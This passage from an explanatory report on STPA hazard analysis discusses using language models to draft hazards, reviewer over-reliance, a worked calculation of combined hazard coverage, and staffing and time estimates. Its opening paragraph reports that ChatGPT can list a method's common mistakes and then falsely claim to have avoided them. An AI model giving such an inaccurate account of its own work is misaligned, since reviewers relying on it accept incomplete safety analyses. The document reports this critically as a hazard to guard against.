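A fluent draft can make a reviewer less careful. Thomas applied STPA to his own arrangement, in which a facilitator works with ChatGPT, and identified an unsafe control action in which the facilitator accepts wrong or incomplete results. One cause is that ChatGPT can correctly list the common mistakes described in the handbook and then wrongly claim to have avoided them. The facilitator takes the accurate list as evidence that ChatGPT understands the method.

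Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, is more concerned about what a draft stops people from considering. Engineers who start from a model's list may search only for the kinds of hazard it contains, spend most of their time correcting it, and doubt a hazard it left out. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking a draft, but did not measure this.

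A simple calculation shows why the order of work matters. Let h be the share of hazards that the engineer finds and a the share that the model finds. If the two searches are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

Suppose the engineer finds 60 per cent alone and the model finds 50 per cent. Working separately, they find 80 per cent between them. If reading the draft first reduces what the engineer finds to 30 per cent, the total falls to 65 per cent. If it reduces that to 10 per cent, the total is 55 per cent, less than the engineer would find alone.

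It is safer for people to analyse the system first and then use a model to look for what they missed. Siddique points out that engineers may still dismiss their own findings when the model's output contradicts them, so they should keep the original list and record a reason for every deletion. People should also agree the losses with the stakeholders, check the control structure against the real system, and confirm that each scenario could happen. A model can be used to fill in the cases, suggest links and look for vague wording, tasks whose results a person can easily check.

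### Staff and time

For a first project, Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training, followed by an analysis with an experienced facilitator. The team should assign each deliverable to someone, hold regular reviews and present the main findings to the people who can act on them, rather than just produce a long spreadsheet. For projects with serious consequences, they advise requiring certified practitioners, a written implementation plan and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer.

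The number of commands gives a rough estimate of how long an STPA will take. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives the example of a small system whose 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Writing the scenarios at 10 minutes each would take about 53 hours, not counting interviews or review. The XQ-58A team needed about two weeks, including training, but it had expert help and a narrow purpose. A team without enough time should narrow the analysis rather than rush through every scenario.

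Outside analysts can reduce the work for staff, but they may lack local knowledge. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an outside team analysed a radiotherapy system that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. This spared the hospital's clinicians most of the work, but the researchers acknowledge that the team may have overlooked some scenarios. They prioritised scenarios partly by the department's recent experience, so another hospital could not simply adopt the list. An outside facilitator can run the analysis, but the people who operate the system need enough time to correct the control structure and review the scenarios.
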